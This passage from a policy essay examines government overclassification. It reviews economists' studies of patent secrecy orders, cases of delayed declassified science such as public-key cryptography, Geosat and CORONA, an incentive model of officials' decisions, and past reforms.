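Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden ending to estimate the orders' effects. Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, in government archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. The analysis leaves out the Manhattan Project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after the war.

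Gross first compared companies and other patent owners by how many of their wartime applications the government had made secret. All had patented before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order. After adjusting for prewar records, an owner with every application in a field under secrecy was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than one with almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. It was much wider among small owners, but there was no clear effect among owners with contracts from the government's wartime research office. Gross acknowledges that some companies may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. However, large companies are more likely to make that switch, and the decline was greatest among small ones.

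Some companies also lost sales. Gross searched the product catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogs, but almost none from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Secrecy's effect on other inventors is harder to measure, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. Economists often use the number of later patents that cite a patent as a rough measure of how much work followed from it. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year, so a simple comparison would make secrecy look helpful.

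Gross avoided this problem by comparing long secrecy with short secrecy. Because most secrecy orders ended at the same time, secrecy delayed an application from 1940 by about two and a half years and one from 1945 hardly at all. Gross compared each year's secret patents with ordinary ones from the same year and field, and ran the same test on 13,131 patents that officials had considered making secret but did not.

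Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to be cited at least once, after this adjustment. Patents that officials had not made secret showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy was responsible. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions three or four years later, and the gap then faded. The secret ideas seem to have reached other inventors eventually, but late.

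This evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Gross found no clear effect across all inventors, and one appeared only after separating out those without contracts. Separating them was reasonable, since contractors could get permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. The citation records also begin only in 1947, so they don't cover the first year or so after the orders ended.

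Gross also tested whether the orders had kept technology secret, by tracking words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from ordinary patents. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped. The orders therefore appear to have kept the inventions out of print, although wartime censorship and ordinary classification presumably helped. The test covers only published text, so it can't show whether the orders also kept the inventions from spies.

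### Secrecy orders since 1951

Congress made the power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Orders now last a year, agencies can renew them, and inventors can appeal. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), the patent commissioner must impose an order whenever the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security. Like the damage standard, this test is based only on harm.

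Invention secrecy orders are much rarer than in wartime, but their number is rising. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. That year the Patent Office lifted 40 orders and imposed 356, up from 45 in 2020.

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examines how secrecy orders affect later invention, using 2,542 patents that inventors applied for between 1982 and 2000 and that spent time under secrecy. Because nobody can cite a patent they aren't allowed to see, the economists looked at citations to the older, public patents that the secret ones had built on. Suppose a patent from 1980 describes a new antenna, and in 1986 the Patent Office makes an improved version secret. If other engineers would have learned from the improvement, fewer of them will now work on that kind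 of antenna, and the 1980 patent should collect fewer citations than a similar one whose improvement was public.

They compared 505 older patents of this kind with 1,244 others from the same fields and years, matched by the number of citations received up to the year the secrecy began. The economists included only patents kept secret for more than three years, because the Patent Office at the time published nothing until it granted a patent, which usually took about two years anyway.

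While the secrecy lasted, the older patents received about 1.35 fewer citations than the comparison group. That is 41 percent of the average for all the patents in the study, or about 36 percent of the average for the comparison group alone. A statistical model better suited to small counts gives 29 percent, so "about a third" is probably a safer summary than the 40 percent in the paper's conclusion. The loss continued for at least five years after the Patent Office published the secret patents. The results also varied with which later patents the economists counted:

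| Later patents counted during the secrecy | Average | Change with secrecy | Change as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that cite the older patent | 3.31 | −1.35 | −41% |
| Those from Pentagon research contractors | 2.20 | −0.60 | −27% |
| Those from everyone else | 1.26 | −0.90 | −72% |
| Those in fields with no secrecy orders | 0.63 | −0.24 | −38% |
| All with similar text, cited or not | 3.36 | −0.82 | −24% |
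| All with very similar text, cited or not | 0.96 | −0.50 | −53% |

The drop in citations probably wasn't just a result of inventors continuing to invent but no longer applying for patents in sensitive fields. Pentagon contractors would have known best which fields were sensitive, yet their citations fell less than everyone else's. The decline in fields without any secrecy orders is also hard to explain this way. When secrecy lasted less than a year, and so probably delayed nothing, the economists found no clear effect.

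Citations from inventors more than 500 kilometers away fell, but those from closer inventors did not clearly fall. Nearby inventors may hear about new work in other ways or already be working on the same problems. The economists could not tell how much of the loss came from the missing patent documents and how much from inventors having to keep their work out of conferences and journals.

They concluded from the missing citations that the Act succeeds in making secret technology less visible but, unlike Gross, they did not test this separately.

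It is unclear how much the country lost to secrecy overall, either during the war or later. An engineer who never hears about a new antenna may invent something else that is just as useful. Gross notes that the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. A secrecy order also takes away commercial rights, so secrecy may have different effects on scientists who have no interest in patents.

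### Laser guide stars

Air turbulence blurs the view through ground-based telescopes. Adaptive optics corrects the blur by measuring the distortion in a bright star's light and bending a flexible mirror to cancel it. Most of the sky has no star bright enough, but astronomers can use a laser to make an artificial one high in the atmosphere. The physicist William Happer proposed this in a classified paper in 1982. According to *Laser Guide Star Adaptive Optics*, a review of the technique, the French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie independently proposed it in public in 1985.

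*Making Stars to See Stars* (Collins, 1992) reports that the Pentagon had worked on adaptive optics since the 1970s and declassified much of the work in May 1991. By then, its researchers knew that civilian astronomers were about to repeat much of it. The program also seems to have needed outsiders. A colleague of the physicist Claire Max recalled in a Web of Stories recording that Max persuaded the Air Force to open the work by arguing that it would get nowhere unless people outside could examine it.

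Without secrecy, astronomers would have had the idea three years earlier, and probably the test results a few years earlier. But they may not have had better pictures much sooner. The Keck Observatory in Hawaii, which has two of the world's largest telescopes, did not expect its laser to be fully working until mid-2002, eleven years after the release, according to SpaceNews' *Brings Astronomers Closer to Unveiling the Entire Sky with Adaptive Optics*. Money and engineering were therefore probably bigger obstacles than secrecy.

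### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, showed that in principle this was unnecessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret. It also made little use of the work, partly because computers were still too slow.

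American researchers made the same discoveries without knowing about the British work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method like Williamson's in 1976, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman produced one very close to Cocks's. Secrecy therefore delayed the public's access to these methods by about three or four years. Internet commerce did not come to depend on them until the 1990s, so the delay probably made little practical difference.

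GCHQ may have lost more by keeping public-key cryptography secret than the public did. Diffie and Hellman saw that the same idea could produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The British researchers apparently missed this, and it might have been noticed sooner if more people had read their work.

GCHQ had a good reason for secrecy in 1973, because publication could have given hostile governments better codes. That reason had largely gone by 1977, but the agency did not reveal its part in the discovery until December 1997, the month after Ellis died. The last twenty years of secrecy mostly deprived the inventors of credit and historians of an accurate story.

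The American government tried to control public work on codes as well. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep a new encryption device secret. His university protested, and the office lifted the order within about two months.

### The seafloor and Arctic ice

An underwater mountain's gravity pulls extra water toward it, raising the sea surface above it by a meter or two. A satellite can measure these bumps by radar, and scientists can use them to work out the shape of the seafloor. The US Navy launched the Geosat satellite in March 1985 and spent eighteen months taking these measurements. The Navy kept the measurements secret because small variations in gravity affect the path of a missile fired from a submarine.

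The Navy released the data for the far southern oceans in the early 1990s and the rest in July 1995. By then a European satellite, ERS-1, had made similar measurements, so there was little left to protect. In 1997 the geophysicists Walter Smith and David Sandwell combined the satellite data with depth readings from ships to map most of the world's seafloor in detail.

If the Navy had released all its data when it finished in 1986, and scientists had needed the same two years, they would have had a map in about 1988. They might have taken longer, because they would have had weaker computers and no European data to combine with the Navy's. A delay of five to nine years seems plausible, which makes this a more serious loss than the first two. Missile accuracy was a real concern in 1986, though it was probably less pressing after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

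From 1958, American submarines also crossed the Arctic under the ice, using sonar to measure how far the ice extended below the surface. Satellites could show how much of the ocean the ice covered, but for decades they could not measure its thickness well. The Navy kept most of the sonar records secret because they revealed where its submarines had been. During the 1990s it took civilian scientists on several voyages and began to release the older records, after making the positions and dates less precise. This was a sensible compromise, since climate scientists rarely need to know where a submarine was on a particular day.

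In 1999 the oceanographer Drew Rothrock and two colleagues compared Navy records of Arctic sea ice from 1958 to 1976 with measurements from the 1990s. At the places they compared, the ice had thinned by about 40 percent. This was important early evidence of a warming Arctic, but openness might not have produced it much sooner. Later work with more of the Navy's records found that most of the thinning came after about 1980 and was fastest around 1990, so a scientist with all the data in 1985 might have seen little change. In 1990 the British researcher Peter Wadhams had already reported thinner ice north of Greenland, using measurements from British submarines. With full access, scientists might have found the wider trend in the early or middle 1990s, a few years before they did.

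### CORONA photographs

CORONA, the first American spy satellite program, returned film from orbit between 1960 and 1972. In February 1995, President Clinton ordered the release of more than 860,000 photographs from CORONA and two related programs. The best show objects about two meters across. The first civilian Landsat satellite, launched in 1972, could not distinguish anything much smaller than 80 meters.

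Archaeologists have used the CORONA pictures to trace ancient roads across Syria and Iraq that are now hard to see on the ground. In 2023 a team led by Jesse Casana reported finding 396 previously unknown Roman forts in old spy photographs of the region. Farming, towns and reservoirs have damaged or covered many such sites since the photographs were taken.

The pictures would have been hard to release in the 1960s because they would have shown the Soviet Union what American cameras could see. This reason for secrecy weakened after CORONA ended and President Jimmy Carter publicly acknowledged in 1978 that the United States used photographic satellites. If Carter had released the oldest pictures then, archaeologists would have had them about seventeen years earlier, when they could still have visited some of the sites that later disappeared. The delay did not make the photographs themselves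 less useful, and they may be more useful now that researchers can compare them with fifty years of later images.

### Selected cases and military money

These five cases are famous because the releases were useful or surprising. Scientists have probably ignored most other declassified technical papers, so keeping a typical report secret has likely harmed science much less. More valuable work may also still be secret. It would help to take a random sample of declassified research and ask scientists what they would have done with it if they had seen it earlier, but nobody seems to have done this.

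Military money also produced much of this knowledge. The Independent found it ironic that secret Pentagon research had made possible many advances in astronomy, which has very little military use. No university would have sent a submarine under the Arctic in 1958 or dropped film from orbit in 1960. Without the military programs, scientists might never have had the data. This is a good argument for funding such programs, but it does not justify keeping the results secret once the military reason for secrecy has gone.

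Some scientific secrets were worth keeping. Early in the Second World War, American physicists held back their measurements of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly and largely gave up on graphite, a form of carbon, as a material for controlling a nuclear reaction. The Americans used graphite in the first reactors, including those that made plutonium for bombs. The Energy Department guide suggests that German research would probably have gone much better with the correct figure. Some historians think cost mattered more to the German decision, but publishing the measurements would still have been a considerable risk.

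## Why do officials withhold too much?

The Navy officers who kept the Arctic sonar records secret had little to gain from releasing them, because the benefits would have gone to climate scientists. But if another country had used the released records to find a submarine, someone in the Navy would have had to explain the release. Most explanations of overclassification start from this kind of imbalance.

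*Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011) gives one of the fullest versions of this argument. The report, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, concludes that officials have many reasons to classify and almost none to refrain. It mainly explains why officials break the classification rules. The same incentives can also lead them to classify information when the rules allow it but secrecy does more harm than good, although the rules are partly to blame in those cases.

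### Who gets the blame

In 1956 the Coolidge Committee observed that a subordinate who let sensitive information out might be "severely criticized", but that superiors rarely criticized anyone for protecting too much. Half a century later, the 9/11 Commission wrote that officials who share information risk criminal, civil and administrative penalties, while "no one has to pay the long-term costs of over-classifying information".

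The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush set up after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, reached a similar view. It wrote in *Information Sharing*, a chapter of its 2005 report, that agencies that collect intelligence "may systematically undervalue the need to share information" and so should not decide who gets to see it. It found that people had to answer for security failures but not for failures to share. The commissioners still thought that limiting access would often be the right decision.

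The written penalties are more even than those applied in practice. President Nixon's order allowed a reprimand for repeated abuse of classification, President Carter's added suspension and dismissal, and President Obama's also covers negligent overclassification. But Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that any official had ever lost a job or classification authority for overclassifying.

The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) describes interviews with 21 original classifiers and 129 derivative ones. They knew penalties existed, but none gave an example of anyone receiving one. This supports the claim that overclassification goes unpunished. But the penalties they discussed also cover careless disclosure, so formal punishment may be rare for both mistakes. If so, officials are probably reacting to a few severe cases, or to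 what their bosses will think of them.

Some of the best evidence that blame matters comes from the period after September 11, when Congress and the public blamed agencies for failing to pass on warnings. The 9/11 Commission noticed that officials had begun to circulate practically every reported threat, "however dubious", even to the president. Many of these officials had presumably worked in the same agencies before the attacks, when they shared much less. But they also had more reason to fear another attack, so blame may not explain the whole change.

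### Classifying is quick and free

An official who wants to leave a document unclassified should check it for anything sensitive, which takes time. Classifying it may take only a few clicks, because many secure computer systems offer a menu with the classification level already filled in. Former officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted that, under tight deadlines, they had classified nearly everything they wrote before a decision.

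Officials can easily skip the steps that are supposed to slow them down when they classify a document. According to Goitein and Shapiro, someone classified the first Justice Department memo authorizing waterboarding by stamping it "Top Secret", without following any of the other procedures. The stamp helped keep the details of the interrogation program from Congress and the public for years.

Herbert Lin, a specialist in computing and security policy, argued in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (2014) that Goitein and Shapiro had missed a major cause of overclassification. He pointed out that classifying is a free good, meaning its users pay nothing for it, and economists expect people to overuse free goods. The government pays for guards, safes and background checks, but an office that classifies one more memo sees no difference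 in its budget.

Lin's explanation is probably right, but it rests on basic economics, not on a comparison of offices that pay for secrecy with offices that don't. It also can't be the whole explanation, because leaving a memo unclassified is free too. Making classification free mostly removes a reason to stop and think, so even a weak motive for secrecy is enough to lead an official to classify.

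### Turf, status and embarrassment

Secrecy can make a document, and its author, seem more important. Goitein and Shapiro repeat a retired intelligence official's complaint that papers without a classification marking went to the bottom of the pile. A general told an expert on secrecy that he read only documents marked Top Secret. The Moynihan Commission noted that many people had held the authority to classify simply because it was a mark of status.

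Agencies also classify information to keep it from each other. Former intelligence officers told the Washington Post that the CIA had raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it. A Reagan administration official guessed, without a count to support it, that protecting turf accounts for as much as 90 percent of classification.

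It can be hard to tell whether officials withhold information to protect their turf or out of ordinary caution. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation* (2013) describes an official in the Criminal Division who had written a classification guide but did not use it. He made a new original classification decision for each document, partly because he thought this gave him more control over who received the information. The Drug Enforcement Administration did something similar, and also marked documents to stop readers from sharing them without permission. Its officials said that other agencies had previously misused its information, which had sometimes compromised an operation or damaged relations with another country.

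Officials who told the Moynihan Commission that they had classified information inappropriately said they did so because they did not trust other agencies to protect sensitive papers that had no secrecy marking. They broke the rules, but apparently to protect the information rather than themselves.

In other cases, officials plainly classified information to hide something. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official instructed staff in a memo to mark documents about radiation experiments on humans Secret if they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits. In the 1950s the government took money from Congress for heavy cargo planes, turned the planes into plush passenger aircraft, and classified the photographs. When a congressman wrote to ask about this, officials stamped his letter Secret as well.

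Erwin Griswold, the government's lawyer in the Pentagon Papers case, later wrote that classifiers worry mainly about "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another". He had read many secrets, but he may have remembered the embarrassing ones best.

### Old markings and missing challenges

Officials seem to create many needless secrets by copying earlier practice. When the Justice Department's auditors asked why documents had the wrong markings, officials said they had used old templates or followed habits from previous jobs. One FBI official had classified a form nominating someone to the terrorist watchlist because that was the practice at his former agency. FBI staff routinely cited their classification guide as the source of a decision without opening it. Officials in three parts of the department commonly set documents to be declassified in 25 years without checking what the original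 classifier had chosen.

Copying explains how one mistake becomes thousands, but not why the first mistake was toward secrecy. It may still add to the imbalance, because mistakes toward openness are more likely to be corrected. An analyst who copies from a needlessly secret memo has to keep the marking, while one who finds a real secret in an unmarked document has good reason to report it.

People with clearances can also challenge needless classification, but they rarely do. In fiscal year 2010, they made 722 formal challenges, compared with nearly 77 million classification decisions. Goitein and Shapiro calculated that if even a tenth of those decisions were wrong, people challenged about one in ten thousand of the wrong ones. About 16 percent of the challenges succeeded at least in part.

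Challenging a marking takes time, may annoy colleagues, and brings no reward if it succeeds. The challenge may even go to the person who made the original decision. Many people also don't know that they can object. Of the 254 classification guides that the Defense Department inspectors reviewed, only 37.5 percent explained how to challenge a marking. But the department also lets people raise doubts informally, so the official count must miss some challenges. The few interviewees who had challenged a marking said they were satisfied with the result.

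### A model of the decision

A little algebra shows how much difference these incentives could make. Suppose that releasing a piece of information brings a benefit B, and that with probability p it also causes a harm H. The expected gain from release is B − pH. The public is better off if the official withholds the information whenever pH is larger than B, which is the same as:

**p > B/H**

But the official does not feel all of the harm or all of the benefit. Let *a* be the share of the harm that she feels, whether through blame, a damaged career or a bad conscience, and let *b* be the share of the benefit. She compares apH with bB, and withholds the information when:

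**p > (b/a) × (B/H)**

The right-hand side is her harm threshold, the probability of harm above which she keeps something secret. It depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*, so an official who cared half as much about both harm and benefit would make the same decisions. Fear of blame therefore distorts an official's choices only if she doesn't expect comparable credit for a useful release.

Suppose B is 1, H is 20, and the official has 1,000 items to decide on. The best threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. If she feels all of the harm (*a* = 1) but only a tenth of the benefit (*b* = 0.1), her own threshold is a tenth of that, or 0.5 percent. All of these numbers are invented, because nobody has measured them for real officials.

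| Items | Risk of harm | Expected gain from releasing each | Best decision | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.1% | 0.98 | Release | Release |
| 150 | 1% | 0.80 | Release | Withhold |
| 50 | 10% | −1.00 | Withhold | Withhold |

The official withholds 200 items when she should withhold 50. Releasing each of the 150 extra items would have brought an expected gain of 0.8 units, so the public loses 120 units, or about 13 percent of the 904 that the best decisions would have produced.

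In this example, she produces 784 units, while someone who released everything would have produced 854. But if the 50 most dangerous items carried a 20 percent risk instead of 10 percent, releasing everything would be worse than her excessive caution.

The model also shows why she might not want to do better. If she released the 150 items, she should expect one or two to cause harm. The benefits would be five times as large as the harm, but they would be spread among people who might never learn that she had helped them, while the people harmed could find out that she had signed the release.

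Three-quarters of the official's classification decisions do more harm than good. An auditor might still approve them all, because a 1 percent chance of serious harm from disclosure could well count as damage that "reasonably could be expected".

The model can also include the effort of deciding. Suppose leaving an item unclassified requires a careful check that takes 0.1 units of effort. That cancels the 0.1 units of benefit she would have felt from releasing it, so her threshold falls to zero and she classifies anything that carries any risk. This looks a lot like the behavior of the Pentagon officials who classified nearly all their drafts. If classifying also took effort, or cost her office money, the threshold would rise again.

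Officials can withhold too much without being selfish. The damage standard ignores the benefits of release, so a conscientious official who applies it exactly as written acts as if *b* were zero, except that she disregards very remote risks. Better incentives alone would therefore leave much of the second kind of overclassification in place.

### Other explanations

The incentive account is plausible, but other causes could produce the same excessive secrecy. Officials might honestly fear a rare disaster, be unsure how much harm a release would do, have rules too vague to follow, or be hiding something.

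| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Blame and self-interest | Mistakes mostly toward secrecy, and a change in behavior when blame or credit moves |
| Honest caution about rare disasters | The most secrecy where the worst outcome is terrible, and willingness to tell cleared colleagues who could prevent it |
| Uncertainty about harm | Mistakes in both directions, unless the worst outcomes are far worse than the usual ones |
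| Vague rules | Mistakes in both directions, and fewer where the guidance is clear |
| Deliberate concealment | Needless secrets concentrated around errors and wrongdoing |

Honest caution is the hardest explanation to distinguish from self-interest. An official who feels the full benefit of release but thinks the harm would be 200 instead of 20 will also use a threshold of 0.5 percent. She will withhold the same 200 items as the official who is afraid of blame, so we can't tell their motives apart by counting secrets.

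She may be right. If the harm is usually 20 but is 18,000 one time in a hundred, the average harm is about 200, and 0.5 percent is the correct threshold. The WMD Commission warned that even an accidental disclosure can get agents killed or ruin a technical system that cost billions of dollars. A very low threshold is probably sensible for the names of spies or the details of codebreaking.

Such caution makes much less sense for a family-day invitation or Pinochet's taste in drinks, and officials don't usually defend those secrets by describing a disaster. In the Justice Department audit, people who had overclassified something mostly cited habit or misunderstanding. The main exception was an official in the National Security Division who worried that someone could combine harmless details and expose a secret program. But the auditors were looking for broken rules, so they would not have flagged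 most of the secrets that officials keep out of honest caution.

Officials may also be sincere but biased. Lin suggested that many people in national security would agree that overclassification is widespread but deny that it happens much in their own office, where the topics "are really important". A specialist who has spent years on coastal radar may well overestimate how much an enemy would gain from a memo about it. Such a specialist would need an outside opinion more than a threat of punishment.

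Selective releases are better evidence of self-interest. In the late 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted Congress to approve military aid to El Salvador, it released the part of a CIA report in which Salvadoran officers promised to punish human rights abuses. It kept secret the report's conclusion that the government was "incapable of undertaking a real crackdown on the death squads". A general fear of disclosure can't easily explain why officials released only the helpful part, although publishing the conclusion might also have offended an ally.

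Before the Iraq war, most members of Congress saw only an unclassified summary of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The summary didn't name the agencies that disagreed, and on one key point it left out a dissenting opinion entirely. Some of these omissions may have protected sources, but they also made the case for war look stronger.

Uncertainty about harm doesn't by itself explain why officials withhold too much. If the harm is equally likely to be 10 or 30, the average is still 20 and the best threshold is still 5 percent. An official who was merely unsure would sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. She may lean toward secrecy because there is a small chance of a catastrophe, or because she expects more blame for guessing too low.

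Vague rules also don't fully explain why officials withhold too much, because they can cause errors in both directions. A later Defense Department inspection found that inaccurate or incomplete guides increase the risk of both overclassification and underclassification, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022). The Public Interest Declassification Board was still working on the lack of standard practices in 2025. Many Justice Department staff told auditors that they were more likely to mark information as classified when they were unsure, although under Obama's order they should leave it unclassified if they have significant doubt. The confusion probably causes many of the mistakes, while caution or fear of blame pushes officials toward secrecy.

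Inspectors have found little deliberate concealment. The Defense Department's inspectors did not believe that any of the overclassification they found had hidden lawbreaking, error or embarrassment. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies reached the same conclusion about embarrassment at five agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Clapper told Congress over-classification in 2010 is problem* (2015). A CIA spokesman told the Huffington Post (2014) that the agency's inspector general had found no overclassification in a sample of finished intelligence products.

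These findings are weak evidence against concealment. The Defense review mostly checked procedure, as the Federation of American Scientists complained. An official with something to hide can nearly always offer a national security reason, and an inspector would have to prove that the reason was false. Finished intelligence products are also an unlikely place to find evidence of misconduct, because they are reports written for other parts of the government.

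The samples were also small. If one classified document in a thousand hides wrongdoing, a random sample of 220, the number of documents in the Defense Department's 2013 results, would contain no such documents about 80 percent of the time. But at that rate, the derivative decisions in 2017 would include 49,000 cases.

Concealment therefore probably accounts for a small share of overclassified material, though it may do much of the damage. Lauren Harper wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that administrations of both parties have exploited overclassification, and she was probably right. The large number of routine secrets makes this easier because one more Top Secret stamp looks normal.

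Most needless secrets seem to come from habit and caution that nobody has much reason to question. The evidence for this is mostly interviews and examples. A better test would ask officials to judge the same documents under different incentives, for instance by rewarding only one group for accuracy, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Why officials also leak

Max Frankel described officials who traded secrets with reporters to win support for a policy, damage a rival or improve their own reputations. Officials who were simply too cautious would hardly ever leak, so excessive caution alone does not explain why officials withhold too much.

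The model can explain this if *a* and *b* depend on how the information gets out. An official who signs a declassification order can be blamed for any harm that follows. If she tells a reporter in private, she may feel only a tenth of the harm, because few people will find out who did it. She may also feel half of the benefit, because the story helps her side of an argument. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.5, her threshold rises to 25 percent. She would leak all 1,000 items in the example, including the 50 dangerous ones, each of which does more expected harm than good. The same official can therefore withhold too much in her official work and still tell reporters things she should keep secret.

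The share she feels, *b*, also varies with the information. If a page would embarrass her, *b* is negative, and she keeps it secret even if releasing it carries no risk. If the page would make her agency look good, *b* may be large. The model then covers both concealment and self-serving leaks. It now predicts that officials withhold too much of what mainly helps outsiders and too little of what helps themselves, rather than too much of everything.

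Agencies sometimes release information officially for the same kind of reason. Lin cites Steven Aftergood's argument that agencies declassify when it helps them look legitimate, reassure supporters or correct mistakes in the public record. His examples include records about the Kennedy assassination and the supposed crash of an alien spacecraft near Roswell, New Mexico, in 1947. These releases were probably good for the public too, but an agency with such motives has little reason to release a paper useful only to a fishing crew.

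Officials who face little personal risk can also release information recklessly. In July 2026 President Donald Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his officials, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted a former official who warned that a person in that position could declassify a lot if he didn't care about "getting people killed". In the model, that person has a very small *a* and is likely to withhold too little.

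Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden fit the model less well. They took large personal risks, and a court sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison. Both said that the government had improperly kept the information from the public, so they may have cared much more about the public benefit than most officials do. The Federation of American Scientists criticized the Defense Department's inspectors for not asking whether other employees shared their view.

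If they do, overclassification may cause some leaks. A leaker who released only the 150 needless secrets in the example would do the public some good. But someone who copies a quarter of a million cables can't have checked them all, and will probably release some of the dangerous ones too.

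## Which reforms have been tried, and have they worked?

If officials withhold too much mainly out of habit and fear of blame, telling them to classify more carefully should achieve little. The results of past reforms mostly fit this prediction. The clearest success was a rule that declassified old secrets automatically unless an agency acted to keep them secret. Reforms that relied on officials' restraint have had weaker results, and nobody seems to have tested the main proposals for changing officials' incentives.

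### Secrets that expire

Under President Reagan's order, a document normally stayed secret until someone decided to release it. President Clinton's 1995 order made declassification automatic at 25 years for historically valuable records, so they would be released unless an official acted to keep them secret. By ISOO's count, agencies declassified more than a billion pages in about ten years, compared with roughly a quarter of a billion in the fifteen years before.

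Agencies did most of this work before the rule took effect. Clinton's deadline was 2000, but he and President George W. Bush postponed it until the end of 2006, and agencies spent the extra years checking records for anything they wanted to exempt. The pace fell from about 200 million pages in 1997 to about 30 million in 2005. Agencies had probably released the easiest records first, and in 1998 Congress, worried that nuclear weapons data was being released by accident, ordered reviewers to check old files much more closely.

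The billion pages are good evidence that changing the default gets papers released, but neither they nor the appeals panel's releases do much to show that the papers should never have been secret.

President Obama's 2009 order set up a National Declassification Center, which the Moynihan Commission had proposed, to coordinate the review of old records. Thomas Blanton (2016), the director of the National Security Archive, told a House committee that the center had little power over the agencies. He complained that one classified word could still hold back a whole document.

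### Limits on new secrets

The orders did less to restrain new classification. Clinton told officials not to classify information if they had significant doubt about the need to. Bush dropped this instruction in 2003, and Obama restored it in 2009. If officials had followed it, classification should have risen after 2003 and fallen after 2009, but the government's counts are too rough to test this. Some Justice Department staff were evidently still ignoring the instruction in 2013.

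Obama's order appears to have done better. infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) reports that original classification fell by 43 percent in fiscal year 2011, and that the number of people authorized to do it reached a record low of 2,362. Officials set 70 percent of their original classification decisions to expire within ten years.

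But nearly all classification is derivative, and ISOO counted about 92 million derivative decisions that year, up by about a fifth. Some of the increase may reflect better counting of email. Blanton argued that cutting the number of original classifiers can't keep up with computers that make endless copies.

Many of the people who lost the authority to classify may not have been using it. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO inspected an agency where none of the four people with the authority had used it in nearly 15 years. The inspectors concluded that many of those who still have it do not need it. Taking it away from them is sensible, but it won't reduce the number of secrets.

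### Reviews of what is secret

Agencies can also review their classification guides and remove whatever no longer needs protection. Everyone who uses a guide can then stop classifying the facts removed from it, so one correction can prevent thousands of needless derivative decisions.

The Energy Department made the best-known attempt. Its secretary under Clinton, Hazel O'Leary, was reportedly horrified by the secret radiation experiments on people, and in 1995 she began the Fundamental Classification Policy Review with the stated aim of classifying less. Goitein and Shapiro credit the review with releasing the complete list of American nuclear tests and information about the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Lin says it also released some research on nuclear fusion.

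Some of this credit probably belongs to O'Leary's earlier work, because she had already revealed 204 unannounced nuclear tests in December 1993. Goitein and Shapiro also don't count the categories the department removed. Still, the department released important facts under a leader who wanted less secrecy.

Obama's order required every agency with classification authority to review its guides regularly. In the first round, which ended in June 2012, 25 agencies reviewed 3,103 guides and canceled or consolidated 869 of them, or 28 percent, according to the National Coalition for History. That figure may overstate the change, because an agency can merge two guides without releasing any information. Lin reports that original classification decisions fell by another 20 percent in the following fiscal year, and that ISOO attributed the drop partly to the review.

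ISOO scheduled a second round for fiscal year 2017 and started a third in 2022. Yet nearly all the guides its staff examined in fiscal year 2024 were still deficient. At one agency with a good guide, none of the employees ISOO interviewed knew it existed.

### Training and inspections

Obama's order also requires training in how to avoid overclassification, every year for original classifiers and every two years for derivative classifiers. Anyone who misses it is supposed to stop classifying. Agencies have not enforced these rules well. Of the five that ISOO inspected in fiscal year 2024, four could not prove that all their original classifiers had taken the yearly course, and only one was cutting off access to classified systems for people who had missed their training.

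Inspectors did not measure overclassification consistently enough across the two rounds of inspections under the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 to show whether anything had improved. At the Energy Department, for example, they gave a separate rate for overclassification only in the second round. The Act may have made officials more careful, but the inspections provided better evidence about marking errors than about whether the Act worked.

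The Act also encouraged agencies to consider accurate classification when awarding bonuses. Goitein and Shapiro pointed out that this would be difficult without regular audits, because managers would not know who classified accurately.

### Proposals to change incentives

In 2011 Goitein and Shapiro proposed a package of reforms meant to make officials answer for needless secrecy:

- An official who classified something would fill in a short electronic form describing the damage that disclosure could cause. In an emergency she could classify first and explain within ten days, but the secrecy would lapse if she missed the deadline.
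- Inspectors general would audit randomly chosen classifiers, reading perhaps 20 to 30 documents from each. People who kept doing badly would face retraining, then a bad report in their personnel file, and eventually the loss of their authority to classify.
- Agencies could not punish a derivative classifier for leaving something unclassified when the original instructions were unclear, or an original classifier for a reasonable decision made in good faith.
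- People could challenge a marking anonymously and win about $50 if they succeeded, or $100 if they won on appeal.

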